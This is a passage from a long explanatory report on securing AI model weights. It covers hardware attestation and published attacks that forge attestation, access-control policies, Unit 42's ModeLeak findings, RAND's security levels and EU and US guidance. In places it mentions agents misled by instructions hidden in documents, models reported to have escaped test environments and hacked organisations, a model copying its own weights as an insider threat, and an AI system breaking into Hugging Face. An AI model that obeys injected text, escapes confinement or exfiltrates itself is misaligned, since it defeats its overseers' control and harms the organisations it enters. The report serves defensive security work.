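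OpenAI described GPUs that prove they are genuine and receive weights that stay encrypted until they are loaded. Each GPU would also have its own cryptographic identity, so the developer could encrypt a model so that only particular GPUs belonging to authorised parties could decrypt it. OpenAI called the technology "nascent" and said that its success was "far from given". It also noted that similar protections on ordinary processors have had vulnerabilities.

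A more detailed white paper from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, published in June 2025, covers two ways of getting the weights to the GPU. In the first, only the GPU can decrypt them, and the main processor passes along data it can't read. This is close to what OpenAI described, and it requires trusting much less software. In the second, a protected program on the main processor decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the GPU. Current NVIDIA systems work this way, which is why the hospital's server needs a trusted execution environment on both chips.

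The white paper describes a reference design rather than a system in use. Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, describes the work as a research collaboration. Pattern Labs and Anthropic limit the design to running finished models. A thief can still take an unencrypted backup if the developer leaves one on another server.

### What is in use

Companies can already buy or rent most of the parts. NVIDIA sells GPUs with a confidential mode, Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out protected environments, and Chantasantitam and colleagues say Google and Microsoft also support protected GPUs. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a setup where the model's owner releases the decryption key only after successful attestation. Red Hat, a vendor describing its own design, says this "guarantees" that administrators never see the model, but the claim assumes that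 the hardware and the approved program have no flaws.

Apple, Google and Meta also have private AI clouds in production, according to the LessWrong post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. These clouds use trusted execution environments to hide users' questions from the company that hosts the model. The same environments can protect weights, but a service that hides users' questions doesn't necessarily keep the model's decryption key from its own administrators.

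The evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic is indirect. In his speaker's biography for *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali says he leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, which builds privacy-preserving infrastructure. The summary of his talk describes the subject as "an open area of exploration". OpenAI has also advertised for a *Hardware Platform Security Architect* to align new hardware with its "trusted computing and cryptographic requirements". These sources suggest that OpenAI is still working on the idea, but they don't show that it withholds its weights from unattested machines. The LessWrong post's author thinks Anthropic is probably building a private cloud too, and puts the chance that both companies launch one by mid-2027 at about 70%.

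### Approved programs with flaws

Attestation can show that the hospital's server started the exact program the developer approved, but that program may have a bug. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an error in how the program reads incoming data, which could let an intruder run code inside the protected environment or extract the weights. The program's file would not have changed, so the measurements would still match. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend including as little outside software as possible, since every extra library might contain such an error.

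The developer also has to know that the approved program matches its source code. Whoever compiles the source code into a program could secretly add a function that leaks the weights or the users' questions. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the same source code and confirms that the results are identical. The program can be open to inspection because it contains instructions for obtaining the key and loading a model, but no secrets.

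Fixing a bug doesn't help if the broker still accepts the old version. Someone who controls the hospital's server could start the old program, pass attestation and exploit the known flaw. The developer has to remove the old version's hash from the broker's list, which will lock out any customer who hasn't updated. The broker must also refuse programs running in debug mode, because that mode lets an outsider watch what a program does.

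### Genuine machines that belong to someone else

A rival hospital could buy the same model of server, install the same approved program and download the encrypted file from the same public website. The server's processor and GPU would be genuine, and all its measurements would be correct. If the policy requires only approved hardware and software, the broker will give the rival the key.

As with TPMs, the developer therefore has to recognise the individual machine. It could list the device certificate of the hospital's GPU, which is unique to that card, or require a signature from the TPM key it enrolled earlier. The developer has to update its list after a repair or sale, as with any device key. When there are many devices, Birkholz and colleagues suggest having the owner certify its own devices.

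## How far hardware attestation can be trusted

The developer's key broker checks a signed report about the hospital's server, not the server itself. Anyone who can get the broker to accept a false report can therefore obtain the model's key and read the weights. In 2025 and 2026, researchers produced false reports on Intel and AMD hardware several times, in one case with equipment that cost less than €50.

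### What a verifier has to trust

A report can pass every check and still mislead the developer unless all of these things are true:

- The manufacturer's keys are secret. They include the root key that certifies every chip and the attestation key of each chip. Someone who has one chip's attestation key can sign a report about software that isn't running.
- The chip really does keep outsiders away from protected memory.
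- The firmware is current, because older versions may have known flaws.
- The reference values are right.
- Nobody hostile has physical access to the machine.

An attestation report covers a machine's firmware and software but not its physical custody. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that these reports provide no evidence that the building keeps physical attackers out. Intel engineers Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026) acknowledge in their draft *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* that Intel's reports don't identify who operates the machine either.

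System designers often assume that much of this list holds. *TrustMee* (2026), a design for checking reports, assumes that nobody can make the hardware sign false claims. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that runs AI work on machines with untrusted owners and relies on Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware to hide model weights from them. Recent attacks break these assumptions on many current products.

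### Attacks that need physical access

Researchers disclosed the Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail attacks in autumn 2025. All three require physical access to the server. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where Battering RAM originated, reports that the attack requires less than €50 of hardware and only limited access to the motherboard. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, puts the cost of Battering RAM and WireTap at $50 to $1,000 and reports that they defeated attestation as well as secrecy.

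The WireTap researchers extracted an Intel attestation key from a machine "in fully trusted status" (quoted in SecurityWeek). They told The Hacker News (2025) that a hacker with such a key can pose as genuine Intel hardware while reading the data of anyone who trusts it.

Battering RAM and WireTap worked on servers with the older DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail also worked on the newer DDR5. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a report that TEE.fail takes three minutes, that the attacker must also control the server's operating system, and that it defeats the latest protections from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the company's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 as affected. TEE.fail affects servers like the hospital's, which uses Intel TDX and an NVIDIA GPU.

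In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) described another physical attack, which interfered with protected virtual machines on both Intel and AMD servers and forged attestation reports on Intel TDX. According to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*, the attack device costs under $200 to build, and the attacker needs brief physical access to the machine as well as control of its software.

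### Attacks through software alone

Locks and guards don't stop an intruder who takes over a server through the network. Several of the 2026 attacks need only that kind of control, and most of them affect AMD's SEV-SNP.

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) forged SEV-SNP attestation reports using software alone, and *Mior* (2026), also from ETH Zurich, did the same. The attacker needs control of the server's hypervisor, which runs its virtual machines, and its BIOS, which starts it up. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracted the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan chips, the first generation with SEV-SNP.

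Other attacks make a genuine report much less reassuring, because the host can learn what a program was supposed to hide even if the server started the right one. *StackWarp* (2026) lets a malicious host take control inside a protected virtual machine, and *SKYFALL* lets a malicious host read data from such a machine. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to a paper claiming that a malicious cloud host can infer sensitive data from machines protected by Intel TDX.

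| Attack | Protection affected | Physical access | Equipment cost | False attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP (DDR4) | Yes | Under €50 | Yes, on SEV-SNP |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX (DDR4) | Yes | Up to $1,000 | Yes |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, NVIDIA's confidential mode (DDR5) | Yes | Described only as low | Yes |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP (DDR5) | Yes, briefly | Under $200 | Yes, on TDX |
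| Fabricked (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | No | None | Yes |
| Mior (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | No | None | Yes |
| Milan key extraction (2026) | First-generation AMD SEV-SNP | No | None | Probably, since it exposes the root secret |
| StackWarp (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | No | None | Not reported |
| Skyfall (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | No | None | Not reported |
| TDXRay (2026) | Intel TDX | No | None | Not reported |

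These are researchers' demonstrations rather than thefts. The table also isn't evidence that Intel's products are safer from software attacks than AMD's, because researchers may have spent more time on AMD's.

### The manufacturers' reply

Intel and AMD don't dispute the physical attacks, but they say their products were never meant to stop them. In response to TEE.fail, Intel repeated that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fixes. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* responds similarly to Battering RAM.

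The companies publish these limits. In an April technical paper, Intel (2026) says its memory protection against physical attackers is "partial" for secrecy and absent for replay, in which an attacker gets the processor to accept old data as current. Five months later, DDRop attributed its attack to this lack of replay protection. After WireTap, Intel advised customers to keep servers in physically secure places.

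AMD sometimes goes further than its stated policy. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a physical attack that AMD considers outside its protection, yet the company released firmware fixes in December 2025. AMD and Intel both treat software attacks as problems to solve, although Intel leaves the work of addressing TDXRay to whoever writes the protected program, which for the hospital's model would be the developer.

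Schneier objects to excluding physical attacks, calling physical access "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". A customer who rents a server uses this technology to avoid trusting its owner, who can open the case. *Proof of Cloud* makes a milder criticism. It says that customers are in fact trusting the cloud company not to misuse its physical access. A large company's reputation gives it a reason not to, it says, but the attestation report doesn't show whether the machine belongs to such a company.

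### The developer's own data centre

If the developer also runs the model in its own data centre, with guards at the door and cameras on the racks, the manufacturers' answer seems reasonable. They rely on the building's security to stop physical attackers and on attestation to deal with intruders on the network. The developer still has to trust its technicians and suppliers, as it did before.

The building doesn't protect the developer from a thief who works somewhere else. If the key broker accepts any genuine Intel server that appears to run the approved program, the thief could buy such a server, extract its attestation key and send the broker false reports. Sakurai (2026) designs a defence against this in *TEE Anchor*. The manufacturer's certificate ties each attestation key to one chip's identifier, so a broker that accepts only the developer's own chips would refuse a key extracted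 from the thief's chip.

Software attacks are still possible. If the data centre uses AMD servers, an intruder who gains control of the hypervisor and BIOS could try to use Mior without having to get past a guard.

### The hospital's server room

Schneier's objection applies in full to the hospital, where the people with physical access are the ones the developer wants to keep away from the weights. TEE.fail and DDRop also require control of the server's ordinary software, which the administrator already has. The administrator can also spend an evening alone with the machine. A $200 device is no obstacle either, because it costs so little compared with training a large model.

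Listing the hospital's chip doesn't solve this problem, because a false report made with that chip's key would carry the right identifier. A locked room keeps out visitors but not the hospital, which can unlock it.

Most hospitals don't want to steal a model, and their contracts and reputations give them good reasons not to. But a single dishonest employee or contractor could steal it, and the developer has no say in whom the hospital hires.

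### Revoking keys and requiring current firmware

A manufacturer can revoke a chip's key after learning that it was stolen, but thefts are hard to detect. The WireTap key came from a machine that still counted as fully trusted. Sakurai adds that a manufacturer may take time to act on a report, and so lets the organisation running the machine withdraw its own approval immediately. On Intel's forum, a user called Elod asked how long Intel takes to reject a stolen key, and whether inspecting a server and then locking it up would rule out theft.

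Requiring current firmware works against flaws that firmware can fix, once customers have the fix. The Hacker News reported in mid-November 2026 that AMD's security firmware for Mior was dated August 12, but that the company planned to give server makers the platform firmware only in December. A broker that required the complete fix in November would have locked out customers who could not yet install it. Sakurai says a real fix for TEE.fail and Battering RAM requires changing the processor's hardware.

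The Milan finding is a bigger problem because it undermines the firmware check itself. AMD gives a chip a different attestation key for each firmware version, so that old firmware can't pass as new. Someone who has the root secret could presumably produce the key for any version, and the machine would then appear up to date to the broker whatever firmware it was running.

### Combining independent evidence

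A second piece of evidence helps if a thief can't forge it the same way. *Proof of Cloud* proposes matching the processor's report with a TPM report that the cloud company vouches for. *Mind the Gap*, a forum post about the same design, describes this as combining the chip manufacturer's root of trust with the data-centre operator's. A thief with a stolen Intel key would then also need to get past the cloud company's system.

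The GPU's report is a poor choice for this purpose, since TEE.fail undermined NVIDIA's protection along with Intel's. Sakurai also objects to TPMs, which have had flaws, including one that attackers could exploit without physical access. TPMs are also slower, taking 300 to 550 milliseconds per report, though this hardly matters to a hospital that loads its model only when the server restarts.

In the hospital's case, the operator is the hospital. Its signature adds little if the developer is worried about the hospital's own staff.

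### Checking whose machine it is, and where

Bronk and colleagues' draft describes Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements, signed statements that a particular chip belongs to a named owner. The broker compares the chip's identifier in the statement with the one in the attestation report. The draft has no built-in way to revoke a single statement, and Intel's tool makes each one valid for five years by default. If the hospital sold its server a year after the statement was issued, the statement could remain valid for another four years, unless the operator reset the chip's identity at the sale, as the draft recommends.

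TEE Anchor uses a similar certificate but also covers AMD and Arm processors, and includes a revocation list. In AMD's own version for cloud companies, the chip signs reports with a key that AMD has certified for the particular company. All of these schemes show who vouches for a machine, but not whether someone has moved it to an insecure location.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of chips and their physical locations. Its requirements include members witnessing the machine in person and a majority vote, and Sakurai describes them as costly. Network timing, which topology certificates use, can support a claim about the region a machine is in, but it can't show whether the machine is in a locked cage or the office next door.

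A client also needs to know that the server it checked is the one receiving its data. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying attestation to an encrypted connection. None prevented a client from checking a legitimate server and then encrypting its data to a malicious one. Sakurai argues that stronger designs fail only if a private key leaks. Software was enough to leak a key on AMD's Milan chips, so Sakurai's view that this should require a physical attack is too optimistic for those chips.

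Revocation and firmware checks are already in use, but most of the evidence about the newer ideas concerns speed. Sakurai ran each TEE Anchor operation at least 200 times and found that TEE Anchor added about 5.2 milliseconds to a check on Intel TDX. The Arm test used an emulator because no production hardware was available. The check is fast, but Sakurai assumes, without testing, that the certified building is secure. Intel's ownership statements are at an earlier stage. Their format is still a draft, and in the forum post *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, the Intel moderator Benny_Intel announced a first tool that extracts the chips' identifiers.

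### What a valid report justifies believing

In its own data centre, the developer can reasonably believe that a valid report comes from one of its machines and that the machine started the approved program. This requires current firmware, correct reference values, good physical security and a list of the developer's own chips. On AMD servers without the fixes for Fabricked and Mior, the developer would also need other evidence that nobody has taken over the host.

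When the same report comes from the hospital, it supports only the weaker conclusion that either the server started the approved program or someone with access to the server faked the report. The report is still useful against a thief who copies the encrypted disk or an outsider who never gets near the machine. It is not enough to protect a model if the developer would find its theft by a dishonest member of the hospital's staff unacceptable.

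## Deciding what an identified requester may download

The developer can be certain that a request comes from the hospital's server and still send it the wrong file, so it also needs rules about which files each requester may download.

The simplest rules attach permissions to roles. Under role-based access control, an administrator defines a role such as "customer" or "release engineer", lists its permissions, and assigns people and programs to it. When an employee changes jobs, the administrator changes one assignment instead of dozens of permissions. Roles become hard to manage when permissions depend on the individual file. If the developer has made a private adapter for each of 300 hospitals, it needs 300 roles to keep the adapters separate, and a busy administrator will be tempted to create one role that can read every adapter.

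Attribute-based access control compares facts about the requester, the file and the circumstances. One rule can then cover all 300 hospitals: a server may read an adapter if it belongs to the organisation recorded as the adapter's owner. This depends on accurate records, because if someone files an adapter under the wrong hospital, the system will deliver it there without reporting an error.

Developers also need to decide what happens when no rule covers a request. If the system allows access by default, every customer can read a newly saved checkpoint until someone remembers to restrict it. Refusing by default prevents this. It also makes mistakes easier to find, because a hospital will complain the same day if it can't get its update, but has no reason to call if it can read too much.

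Least privilege means giving each identity only the access its task needs. This is hard to maintain because tasks change and people rarely ask an administrator to remove access they no longer need.

### Expiring grants and approval by two people

Suppose the hospital downloads four updates a year. If its permission never lapses, a thief with its key can download files at any time. If the developer instead opens a four-hour window for each update, the thief can download them during only 16 of the year's 8,760 hours. Like a short certificate lifetime, this helps mainly against someone who finds an old key in a backup, because a thief who is already on the hospital's server can wait for the next window.

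A developer can require two people to approve the most sensitive actions, so that one dishonest employee or one stolen account is not enough to release a model. The benefit depends on whether the approvers check independently. If an attacker can fool any one approver 10% of the time, two who check independently will both be fooled 1% of the time. If the second approver just trusts the first, the figure stays close to 10%.

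The approvers also need to see what they are approving. Someone who agrees to "the hospital's update" has agreed to whatever file the download script requests. An approval should name the file (preferably by its hash), the receiving server and the time.

### One request under two policies

A strict policy for the hospital might read as follows:

1. Refuse any request that these rules don't allow.
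2. The hospital's enrolled server may download the current version of the 70-billion-parameter model and no other file.
3. The download must start between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. on the night named in the approval.
4. Two of the developer's employees must approve each delivery, and one of them must first confirm the order with the hospital by phone. Neither may be the person who asked for the delivery.
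5. Each approval covers one complete download. If the server requests more than 150 GB, cut the connection and alert the security team.
6. In an emergency, one security officer may approve a repeat download of the same file, to the same server or its enrolled spare. Two colleagues must review this decision the next morning.
7. Record every request, including those refused.

The loose version of the access policy has a single rule, which lets any logged-in customer read the model store. Someone may have written it when the store held only one model and the rule did no harm.

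During an overnight update, the hospital's server connects with its own key. Because a contractor has edited the download script, the server requests an adapter that the developer made for a rival hospital.

| Check | Strict policy | Loose policy |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a known customer's server? | Yes | Yes |
| Has this customer bought this file? | No | Not checked |
| Have two people approved this file for this server tonight? | No, they approved a different file | Not checked |
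| Result | Refusal and a log entry | The server receives the adapter |

A 1 GB adapter would take 8 seconds to download on the hospital's line. The 150 GB limit wouldn't have stopped it, so preventing that download depends on the rule about which file the hospital may have. Under the loose policy, the log would record an ordinary download by a known customer.

A request for the right model succeeds under both policies. The developer could therefore deliver updates for years without noticing that its rule is too loose, unless someone tests requests that should fail.

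Even the strict policy has gaps. The hospital's staff can copy the model once it has arrived, and an administrator who can edit the policy without anyone else's approval can rewrite rule 2. Changes to the rules should also require a second person's approval.

### Services that fetch files for other people

The hospital's server usually gets files through the developer's download service, which can read every file in the model store because it serves every customer. The store checks the download service's identity, and the check passes because the service is genuine. If the download service doesn't check what the hospital has bought, it will, if asked, use its own permission to fetch the rival's adapter and send it to the hospital.

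Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it uses its own broad rights to act for someone who has few. Each system does what its settings allow, and nobody has to steal a credential or break into anything.

One remedy is for the download service to pass the hospital's identity to the store, so that the store can check the hospital's rights as well. Another is to give the service a narrow, short-lived permission for each request, similar to Hugging Face's storage tokens, so that a mistake in the service exposes one file rather than the whole store.

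AI agents are useful for acting on a user's behalf, but they are easily tricked into misusing their access, which is known as the confused deputy problem. An agent that can read the whole model store may follow instructions from anyone who can put text in its input, including instructions in a document it was only asked to summarise.

### ModeLeak: too much access on Google's Vertex AI

Vertex AI is Google's platform for training and running models. *ModeLeak*, a report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described two ways the platform gave users' code more access than the users had. The Hacker News (2024) covered the findings that November.

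Customers can run their own code on Vertex AI to tune a model. Unit 42 found that this code ran under one of the platform's own identities, called a service agent. By default, the service agent could read, write and delete everything in the customer's project storage and read all the database tables in the project, which is a shared workspace. A user whose only relevant permission was to start tuning jobs could therefore access data that nobody had meant to share with them.

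Vertex AI differs slightly from the download service above. A confused deputy acts on someone else's behalf, whereas Vertex AI let the user's code run with the service's own identity. Both problems arise because a service has far more access than the job requires.

Unit 42 also deployed a doctored model in its own test project, to imitate a company that unknowingly installs a malicious model from a public site. The model ran under an identity with read-only access, which was enough for the researchers to copy all the other models deployed in the project, including those of other teams.

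They also copied the adapters of fine-tuned language models. The files were in storage that the doctored model's identity could read. Google had greyed out the export button for these models in its web console, but this only stopped users from exporting them through the console. A customer who saw the greyed-out button might have assumed that nobody could take the models out.

Unit 42 told Google about both problems, and Google fixed them, as SC Media also reported. Unit 42 copied models only from its own test project, so the experiment doesn't show that one customer could have copied another's models, or that anyone actually stole one. It does show that read-only access can be harmful, because anyone who can read a model file can copy it.

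Broad permissions on the platform were a problem again in 2026, when Unit 42 showed how an AI agent on Vertex AI could be turned against a customer's whole cloud environment. Google responded by revising its documentation to explain which accounts and resources the platform uses. The changes help customers who read them and then tighten their settings.

### RAND's five security levels

For its 2024 study on protecting weights, RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. The study describes five levels of security, each defined by the attackers a system should usually be able to stop. Much of the later advice on protecting weights can be compared with this study.

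| Level | Attackers | Examples of access measures added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Least privilege, multifactor login, an access log |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, hardware security keys for sensitive actions |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Caps on the number of people with access, expiring permissions, approval by several people, limits on output |
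| 4 | Most operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, trusted execution environments |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network or specialised secure hardware, keys that nobody can recover if lost |

RAND said in 2024 that level 5 wasn't yet achievable. The levels are meant to help a security team judge whether its measures fit the attackers it worries about. RAND also said they were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

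Level 3 has the most detailed rules about who may do what. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a system that limits output, up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. Nobody's access is permanent. At least two people must approve changes to sensitive code, and each new copy of the full weights needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security.

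RAND's experts disagreed strongly about capping the number of people with access to model weights. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. RAND suggests that better interfaces can ease the conflict, because a researcher who can run experiments without reading the weights doesn't add much risk.

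RAND considered models that run on a customer's premises, but its level 3 doesn't allow even authorised users to read the weights directly. The hospital can't meet that condition while the unencrypted file is on its disk, however well the developer secures its own building. Sending the file encrypted and releasing the key only to a checked machine would come closer.

In 2026, RAND wrote that most leading developers might already be using measures like those at the lower levels, but this was a guess about common practice and was not based on inspections.

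### Limits on outgoing data

A model's answers are tiny compared with its weights, so a developer can limit how much data leaves the machines that hold the weights and still let people use the model. Even an intruder with every password would then need a very long time to copy the weights out.

For level 3, RAND gives the example of a research server that can send out 400 KB per hour. At that rate, copying the hospital's 140 GB model would take 350,000 hours, or about 40 years. RAND advises assuming that a thief would compress the weights to 4 bits each, since models still work fairly well that way. This would shrink the file to 35 GB and cut the copying time to about 10 years. A thief might also find part of a model useful, so RAND recommends a further safety margin of at least tenfold.

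Some of RAND's illustrative figures are hard to reconcile. RAND suggests keeping total output below 1% of the size of the weights per year, but also allowing each approved researcher 1 GB a month, with perhaps 50 such accounts. One researcher could then take 12 GB a year, or 1.2% of a 1-terabyte model, and all 50 could take 600 GB. The monthly allowance would slow down one dishonest researcher but would not keep the total within the 1% limit.

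At level 4, the limit covers every continuous connection out of the protected area, and hardware enforces it, for example with low-capacity cables. RAND suggests a ceiling of 5% of the weights per year but says choosing the right figure needs more research. For a 1-terabyte model, 5% is 50 GB a year, or about 1,600 bytes per second. At 6 bytes per word, that is roughly 260 words per second for all users together. Compressing the text would help, and a developer can run several protected areas, each with its own limit, but the limit would still be very tight for a popular service.

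This may explain why RAND recorded a "heated debate" about such limits. Some of its experts thought the limits were extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate work. Others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm that work. Both groups could be right about different systems, because a research server has far fewer users than a public chatbot.

The hospital's download sends out all the weights in 19 minutes, so a limit on outgoing data can't apply to deliveries. The developer needs a separate route for them, with the strictest approval rules because the limit doesn't protect that route.

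### RAND's newer guide and the EU's code of practice

RAND returned to the subject in February 2026 with a broader guide, *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), which covers all kinds of AI systems from design to daily operation. Its controls for weights include access based on role and privilege, encryption, a central inventory of models, and separate network segments for the systems that process weights. The section on deployment, *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, also recommends hardware-based encryption for stored weights.

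The newer list is easier to follow than the 2024 levels but much less demanding. It doesn't include approval by two people, certificates for requesters or a cap on outgoing data. Hardware-based encryption protects a stored file but, unlike a hardware check, doesn't establish which machine is requesting it.

The European Union's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI is more specific. Its security chapter applies to developers of the most capable models, which the EU considers a possible "systemic risk". For weights that the developer hasn't released, it lists these measures among others:

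- a register of every device and location that stores the weights, with an alert if someone copies them to an unmanaged device;
- multifactor login for the people and software that need access, with a review of who has it at least every six months;
- strong encryption, with the keys stored in a Trusted Platform Module;
- trusted execution environments that pass attestation, "as appropriate";
- limits on the output of interfaces that have access to the weights.

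The list doesn't mention two-person approval or digital certificates. But like RAND's level 3, it includes 802.1X, a standard that can use certificates to log devices in to a network.

Under the code, AI models count as possible insider threats, and developers should guard against a model copying its own weights out. The code defines a non-state outside attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation and start with no access to the company. A developer can drop the security measures once it publishes the weights or securely deletes them. A model is also exempt if a more capable model is freely downloadable.

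CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. The act is binding, even on developers that ignore the code. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these developers may show by other means that they comply, and the European Commission's power to enforce the rules was due to start on August 2, 2026.

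### Guidance in the United States

The most recent American document is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published in October. It concerns AI agents during training and testing, which the government now calls "super intelligence" agents. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports as background that, over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations.

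The agencies recommend giving an agent only the access its task requires. Where possible, the agent should be able to contact only a short list of approved network addresses, through a gateway that the developer monitors. They tell developers to pay particular attention to any channel through which an agent could copy model weights. They also advise developers to expect agents to find and exploit configuration mistakes often, so a loose download policy is a more urgent problem than it was when only people were looking for one.

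The technical controls in the guidance don't include certificates, attestation or approval by two people. A list of approved addresses restricts where data can go, but not how much. All ten practices are voluntary.

Other American measures are voluntary or unfinished. Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary of a June 2 order, says the order rules out mandatory licensing and invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. The summary mentions no rule about who may download weights. The White House finished the resulting framework in August but hadn't published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders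 couldn't tell about it, including which models it covers.

NIST is also adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI systems, including model weights. An outline NIST issued in January 2026 lists a planned volume for AI developers. That volume could eventually give companies a common checklist, which the October guidance doesn't provide.

The table compares the controls for weights in the two RAND documents and the EU code with the technical controls for agents in the October guidance.

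| Document | Certificates | Hardware checks | Approval by two people | Limits on outgoing data | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Only indirectly, through 802.1X | Yes, at level 4 | Yes, from level 3 | Yes, from level 3 | No |
| Hodgson and colleagues | No | No, only hardware-based encryption | No | No | No |
| *Code of Practice* | Only indirectly, through 802.1X | Yes, attested environments | No | Yes | No, but the law behind it is |
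| NIST, NSA and CISA | No | No | No | Limits destinations, not amounts | No |

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have said

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all signed the EU code in 2025. Their own statements about protecting weights add some detail, but the companies often revise their safety policies, so a measure announced one year may have changed by the next.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said that two people had to authorise any access to the weights. It had also begun to limit the bandwidth out of the systems that hold the weights, so that it could notice and block an unusually large transfer. Anthropic described these limits as preliminary, and aimed its measures mainly at capable non-state attackers.

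OpenAI wrote in June 2024 that access to the storage for its research models' weights required approval from several people, and that its research systems could send traffic only to approved internet addresses. It did not list a digital certificate or a hardware check as a condition of access. OpenAI separately proposed that GPUs should be able to prove their identity in the future.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in February 2025, recommends a RAND level from 2 to 4 for each dangerous capability a model might develop, instead of listing its own controls. It therefore calls for approval by several people and limits on output only at the higher levels. RAND's level 2 doesn't try to stop insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

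The companies wrote these policies themselves and can rewrite them. SB 53, a California law signed in September 2025, required large developers to publish and follow an approach to securing unreleased weights, but let them choose the controls.

### Delays and emergencies

Strict rules slow down research. At level 3, RAND wants security staff to review sensitive actions before anyone carries them out, and accepts that this may cause significant delays. At level 4, a change to the code that controls access to the weights has to wait at least 24 hours so that colleagues can object. An engineer who needs five attempts to fix a bug in that code would wait at least five days.

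Some research tools don't fit the rules. RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and studying how they work internally needs full access to the weights. Safety researchers who use this software would have to rewrite it or work on an isolated network, so a rule that protects a model from theft can also make it harder to find out whether the model is dangerous.

Deliveries to customers add to the approval workload. If 300 hospitals each receive four updates a year, the developer has 1,200 deliveries to approve, or nearly five every working day. A senior executive who has to approve each one will probably stop reading the requests carefully. The developer could have the executive approve each new version once, along with a list of the servers that may receive it, and let two junior employees approve the individual deliveries.

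If the hospital's disk fails at 3 a.m., its doctors may lose a tool they rely on while the developer looks for a second approver. For emergencies like this, Rule 6 of the strict policy lets one person approve a repeat download. A thief could invent an emergency to exploit this weaker check, so the rule allows only a file the hospital has downloaded before and a machine the developer already knows.

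RAND warns that requiring approval from several people gives little protection if the system has a way around it, such as a button to force a change through. Rule 6 is a narrow way around it. A developer that can't accept this risk could pay for a night shift with two approvers, or give the hospital a second server that already holds the model. At level 5, RAND puts security well ahead of availability, to the point that nobody can recover a key if its holders lose it.

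### Why developers disclose so little

Most of what outsiders know about access to weights comes from short announcements like those above. Developers have good reason to withhold details that would help a thief, such as which employees can approve a copy and how much data can leave before an alarm goes off. RAND recommends keeping important parts of the system secret at level 4, and hiding some monitoring tools even from most of the company's own staff.

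The same reasoning appears in the EU code, which lets developers remove anything that would weaken their security, along with sensitive commercial information, from the summaries they publish of their safety documents. The exception for commercial information is easier to abuse, because a company could use it to hide an embarrassing gap.

RAND also gives the argument for companies to disclose more about their security. If a leaked model could harm the public, one security team's private judgement affects many people who had no say in it, so outsiders need some way to tell whether a company's measures would stop the attackers it has in mind.

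A company could disclose a good deal without helping a thief. It could say that every copy of the weights needs two approvals, or that no employee has permanent access, without revealing how to fool the approvers. It can keep their names and the alarm threshold secret and have an independent auditor check them. The NIST, NSA and CISA guidance recommends working with outside auditors, but developers can decline.

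## Incidents in which access checks failed

Developers publish little about their access rules, so the public learns about them mostly when they fail. In four incidents since 2023, outsiders got past the checks on a model or on a company that holds models. Meta lost control of the complete weights of its LLaMA models. Fireworks AI lost control of customers' data and credentials, along with some "incomplete" weights. Outsiders used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview without permission, and an AI system broke into Hugging Face.

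The judgements below about which controls would have helped are inferences from public accounts. The companies' investigators have the logs and might disagree.

### LLaMA: approved downloads and a leak

In February 2023, Meta released LLaMA, a family of four language models, to selected researchers. The largest had 65 billion parameters and took up about 130 GB at 2 bytes per parameter. Meta wanted researchers to be able to study the weights, but did not want the weights to become public. Researchers applied with details of where they worked, and Meta decided case by case who could download the files.

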